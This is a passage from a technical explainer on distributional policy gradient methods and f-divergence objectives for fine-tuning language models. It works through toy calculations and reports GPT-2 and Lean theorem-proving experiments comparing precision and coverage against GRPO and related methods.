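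Here η denotes the learning rate, because α has another meaning below. The term in brackets is the pseudo-reward. For f(t) = −log t, the derivative is −1/t and the pseudo-reward is p(x)/π_θ(x), which gives the original DPG with normalized weights.

The next table shows the four divergences that Go and colleagues tested, with w = p(x)/π_θ(x). The last three columns give the pseudo-rewards for the partly trained toy policy (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005), where w is 1.51 for C and 20 for D.

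| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Pseudo-reward | A or B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | w | 0 | 1.51 | 20 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | log w − 1 | −∞ | −0.59 | 2.0 |
| Total variation | ½\|1 − t\| | ½ if w > 1, −½ if w < 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log(1 + w) − log 2 | −0.69 | 0.23 | 2.4 |

The JS divergence adds the KL divergences of p and π_θ from their average, so it is always finite. Its pseudo-reward grows only logarithmically with w, which makes rare D's less disruptive but also pushes D's logit up less. With one logit per sequence, the average push on D's logit is 0.012 for JS and 0.095 for the forward KL. Total variation gives C and D the same pseudo-reward as long as both are less likely under π_θ than under p, so at this point its average pushes are the same as those of REINFORCE with the filter as reward.

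Total variation and JS need an estimate of Z even for a single target, because their pseudo-rewards depend on whether w is above or below 1.

### KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(x) [ r(x) − β log( π_θ(x)/a(x) ) ]

Let the target be p(x) = a(x)exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

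r(x) = β log p(x) − β log a(x) + β log Z

When we substitute this into J, the terms with log a(x) cancel, and what remains is

J(θ) = β log Z − β D_KL(π_θ, p)

The first term is constant, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to p. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in 2022, and Go and colleagues recover the same gradient from their general formula.

In the toy case with the filter as reward and β = 1/log 9, about 0.455, Z is 1.8. The base model has no penalty, and its J is 0.10. The target passes the filter half the time and has a penalty of 0.232, so its J is 0.268, which equals β log Z.

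A smaller β brings the target closer to the filter target but weakens the policy's incentive to reproduce the whole target. At β = 0.1, only 0.04 percent of texts drawn from the target fail the filter, and C and D still appear in the ratio 9 to 1. But a policy that always produces C scores just 0.011 less than the target, about the same loss as if one more text in a hundred failed the filter.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues use this argument to explain why reasoning models lose diversity when reinforcement learning trains them on verified answers. They argue that the filter target preserves every correct solution the base model had, and that diversity is lost when the policy approximates this target with the reverse KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the expected-return objective, and describes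 the KL penalty as only counteracting it. For a fixed β, both explanations describe the same function J. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability under the policy. If this ratio is held constant during differentiation, the update is on-policy DPG with the reward as the unnormalized target.

### Which divergence worked best with GPT-2

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with GPT-2 small. They evaluated each policy on all four divergences where these were finite. They also recorded how well the policy met the requirement, how far it was from the base model, and its entropy, a measure of diversity.

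One task used the target a(x)φ(x)¹⁰, where φ(x) is a sentiment classifier's probability. Training on the reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest classifier scores, but it did not reduce the other three divergences and produced low-entropy text. The other methods reduced all four divergences, and JS did best overall.

However, when every text had to contain a given word, training on the forward KL did worse than every alternative, even when measured by forward KL. The four words ranged from "amazing", which appears in about one in 1,000 base-model texts, to "Wikileaks", which appears in about one in 125,000. The reverse KL is infinite for a filter target, so Go and colleagues tested it only with the softer exponential target.

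No policy can have a lower forward KL than the policy that minimizes it, so this result must come from difficulty in training. Go and colleagues suspect that the variance of the pseudo-reward is the cause. Their ablation supports a training problem. They chose a target with the same architecture as the policy, so the policy could match it exactly, and the forward KL still lagged. In the same test, the reverse KL first caused a sharp drop in entropy, but the policy later recovered the rest of the distribution. This comparison does not test KL-adaptive DPG, because f-DPG samples from the current policy and has no frozen proposal.

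No divergence was best on every task. The reverse KL did best when all the biographies had to concern science and half had to be about women. Total variation did badly when the base model was already near the target, because its pseudo-reward still jumps between −½ and ½ there. JS did better than the forward KL on factual summaries, and it always gave one of the best compromises between meeting the requirement and keeping diversity. Go and colleagues recommend it as a default. On the sentiment task, the divergences ranked in roughly the same order from GPT-2 small to the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

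### Raising the weight to a power

*α-DPG*, which Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a family of divergences that runs continuously from the forward to the reverse KL. For α between 0 and 1, the generator and the pseudo-reward are

f_α(t) = ( t^α − αt − (1 − α) ) / ( α(α − 1) )

−f_α′( π_θ(x)/p(x) ) = ( w^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

Their program drops the constant factor 1/(1 − α). The −1 acts as a baseline, so the main change is from w to w^(1−α). *APO* (2025), a method for learning from preferences, uses the same family with the opposite convention, in which α = 1 gives the forward KL.

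For the same toy policy as before:

| α | Powered weight of C | Powered weight of D | Average push on C | Average push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.51 | 20 | 0.305 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 9.5 | 0.301 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 4.5 | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 0.247 | 0.0036 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.238 | 0.0020 |

At α = 0, this is forward-KL DPG. Near α = 1, the exponent is close to zero, so every passing text has a weight of about 1 and every failing text has a weight of 0. The update is then almost REINFORCE with the verifier as reward.

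α-DPG still differs slightly from REINFORCE for any α below 1. At the policy (0, 0, 0.99, 0.01), REINFORCE leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, while α-DPG raises D. But at α = 0.999 the average gradient on D's logit is only 0.00002, compared with 0.09 for the forward KL. In a real training run, noise could easily hide such a small gradient.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues also prove how α changes the penalty for violations. With s as the policy's acceptance rate and π_b as the distribution of its passing texts,

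D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α) / ( α(1 − α) ) + s^α · D_α(π_b, p)

The first term penalizes failing texts, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among passing texts. As α approaches 0, the formula becomes the forward KL identity from the previous section. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so training mainly pushes the acceptance rate up.

Two policies from that section show the change in priorities. One fails 13 percent of the time but produces C and D in the right ratio. The other never fails, but it produces D only a tenth as often as it should.

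| α | Divergence, fails 13 percent | Divergence, neglects D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.098 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.076 |

The forward KL is slightly lower for the policy that covers D, but at α = 0.5 the policy that neglects D has less than half the other's divergence.

### What a cap removes

Even a powered weight can be very large, so Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues cap the pseudo-reward at M = 10:

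min( w^(1−α) − 1, M )

The cap takes effect when w exceeds 11 at α = 0, 121 at α = 0.5, and 14,641 at α = 0.75. It therefore matters mainly near the forward KL, where large weights are most common.

It is also where a cap does the most to defeat the purpose. A weight is large because the policy produces a text much more rarely than the target does, and recovering such texts is the main reason to use the forward KL. For D, at α = 0 and with Z known exactly:

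| Policy's probability of D | w | Average push without cap | Average push with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.0005 |

Without the cap, the average push stays near D's target share of 0.1 however rare D becomes, because the weight grows enough to make up for the fewer samples. Once the weight reaches the cap, the push shrinks along with D's probability, and it is about 200 times too small when D is very rare.

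Capping the weights lowers the variance. In the second row, D contributes 200 to the second moment of the weights without the cap and 0.006 with it, so a single sample of D causes a much smaller update.

In this simple setting, the policy would still reach p despite the cap, given exact gradients and enough time. At the target all weights are 1, which is below the cap, and the average push on D is positive whenever D is capped. But a real policy trains for a limited number of updates, and the same parameters affect the probabilities of all its texts, so a weak push on D can be outweighed by a stronger push on another text. If the network can't represent p, the cap can also change the policy that training converges to.

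### The experiment in Lean

The 7-billion-parameter theorem prover described earlier is DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on code for Lean, the proof checker used as the filter. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues took about 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset and held out 200 for testing. Training ran for 200 steps, each using four attempts of up to 1,024 tokens at each of 128 problems.

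They tried 13 values of α from 0 to 0.999, all with M = 10 and a leave-one-out baseline. They sampled 256 proofs per test problem at temperature 1. They call pass@1 *precision* and pass@256 *coverage*.

The comparison methods included GRPO, both without a KL penalty and with a strong one (β = 0.1), and three other policy-gradient methods, RLOO, ReMax and GPG. They also included Pass@k training, which rewards success in at least one of several attempts, and the unlikeliness method, which favors proofs that have low probability under the policy.

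| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO, unlikeliness | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
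| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Training with GRPO raised precision by almost 15 percentage points, but the trained model solved 11 fewer of the 200 test problems than the base model when given 256 attempts per problem. Training with α = 0.25 raised precision by about seven points, and the trained model solved four more problems than the base model. Larger values of α generally gave higher precision and lower coverage.

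Training with GRPO or α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy but left many hard ones unsolved. With α = 0.25, the model failed on only three problems that the base model could solve. It also used a wider range of lemmas than the GRPO model. The entropy of its lemma choices was 3.87, compared with 2.60 for GRPO and 4.14 for the base model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues inspected 16 samples per model on one problem, and the GRPO model produced the same proof every time.

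They report no ablation of the cap, only that α-DPG is unstable without it when α is about 0.5 or less. This instability is puzzling because their estimate of Z_c should already limit the weights. The program estimates Z_c from the same four attempts that it then weights, so the four normalized weights average at most 1. None can exceed 4, so a cap that begins at 11 would never take effect. Weights above 4 could still occur if the program recalculates the policy's probabilities after estimating Z_c, for instance when it makes several updates per batch.

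Normalizing over four attempts also weakens the correction for neglected texts. If the toy policy produces one D and three C's, D's weight is about 3.3 instead of 20. If only one attempt passes, its weight is 4 whether it is a C or a D. On average, the gradient on D's logit is less than a fifth of the exact forward-KL gradient. The run at α = 0 therefore probably did not closely approximate forward-KL training, which may partly explain why its results are so close to those at α = 0.25.

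### What the precision–coverage frontier supports

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues claim that most α-DPG models lie on or near the Pareto frontier, where a model can't improve on one score without getting worse on the other. The table supports this, since for every other method, one of the settings α = 0.25, 0.96 or 0.997 does at least as well on both scores.

But α-DPG had 13 points that could fall on the frontier, while most competitors had one. Coverage was also measured on only 200 problems, and α = 0.25 leads pass@k training by two of them. Coverage falls from 86.0 percent at α = 0.96 to 81.5 percent at 0.97, then rises to 83.5 percent at 0.98, which suggests that differences of a few points are partly noise. The gap between low α and GRPO is more convincing because it is much larger, at 15 problems.

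The comparison also uses a single temperature. Lowering the temperature makes a model favor its most likely tokens, which may improve the precision of the α = 0.25 model. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, argue that raising the temperature often fails to improve coverage. It also makes unacceptable tokens more likely, so it can reduce both coverage of the target and quality. This is a reason to train for coverage and lower the temperature afterward, but testing that here would require precision–coverage curves for each model at several temperatures.

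Lean is an unusually favorable domain because it checks proofs exactly. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) contrasts this with the string matching and unit tests common in mathematics and coding studies. If a filter accepts wrong answers, the target includes them, and a policy trained for coverage will learn to produce them. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. They also warn that looser adherence to a verifier, though harmless in theorem proving, could be more worrying when the filter enforces a rule about a model's behavior.

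Coverage can improve even when a model uses fewer approaches to solve each problem. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter model raised pass@32 from 60.3 to 65.1 percent, while a measure of how many solution approaches appear in 16 samples fell from 2.30 to 1.71. None of the diversity-aware methods tested preserved the variety of approaches significantly better than GRPO. The entropy of lemmas in the Lean experiment is some evidence that the proofs vary, but it doesn't show whether they use different ideas.

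Work from 2026 has yet to show how α-DPG performs in other domains. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, compares its method with five diversity-preserving alternatives on competition mathematics, but α-DPG is not among them.

### Forward KL as a penalty instead of an objective

The forward KL can also serve as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes this under the name DPH-RL. Its general objective is the average reward minus a multiple of a divergence between the policy and the base model a, such as the forward KL D_KL(a, π_θ). The base model's distribution includes wrong answers, whereas DPG's target contains only answers that pass.

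In the toy case, with the filter as reward and a forward-KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the best policy passes the filter 91 percent of the time. It keeps C and D in the ratio 9 to 1, but it must also keep producing A and B, because the penalty requires it to cover everything the base model produces. With a reverse-KL penalty of the same strength, the best policy passes 99.96 percent of the time.

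Li and colleagues avoid much of this problem by treating easy and hard prompts differently:

1. Before training, sample several answers per prompt from the base model and set aside the prompts it answers almost perfectly.
2. Draw one more answer for each of these prompts, and keep the prompt in this group only if the answer is correct.
3. During training, use the stored answers to keep the policy close to the base model on the easy prompts.
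4. On all other prompts, maximize the reward with no divergence penalty.

With the forward KL, the third step is supervised training on correct base-model answers, much like DPG with a fixed proposal but with only one sample per prompt. Nothing protects diversity on the hard prompts, where rare solutions matter most. Li and colleagues also offer a JS version, and report that DPH-RL beats GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

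A forward-KL penalty does not guarantee diversity when the rewards differ. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimal policy can put almost all its probability on one strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large compared with β. Suppose the base model uses the best strategy half the time, and every other strategy succeeds at least five percentage points less often. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy uses the best strategy at least 99 percent of the time. The proof does not apply to DPG's filter target, where a less reliable strategy keeps the share it had of the base model's correct answers.

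The evidence on which penalty works better is mixed. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL did better than the forward KL on mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

There is a similar disagreement about forgetting, but the two claims are compatible because they concern forward KLs with different reference distributions. Li and colleagues found that models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or none, could answer only about 85 percent of the problems they had solved before. Their own penalty uses the forward KL from the old model, which protects what that model could do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning preserves old knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes the forward KL from the new training data. Covering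 that data can draw probability away from older skills.
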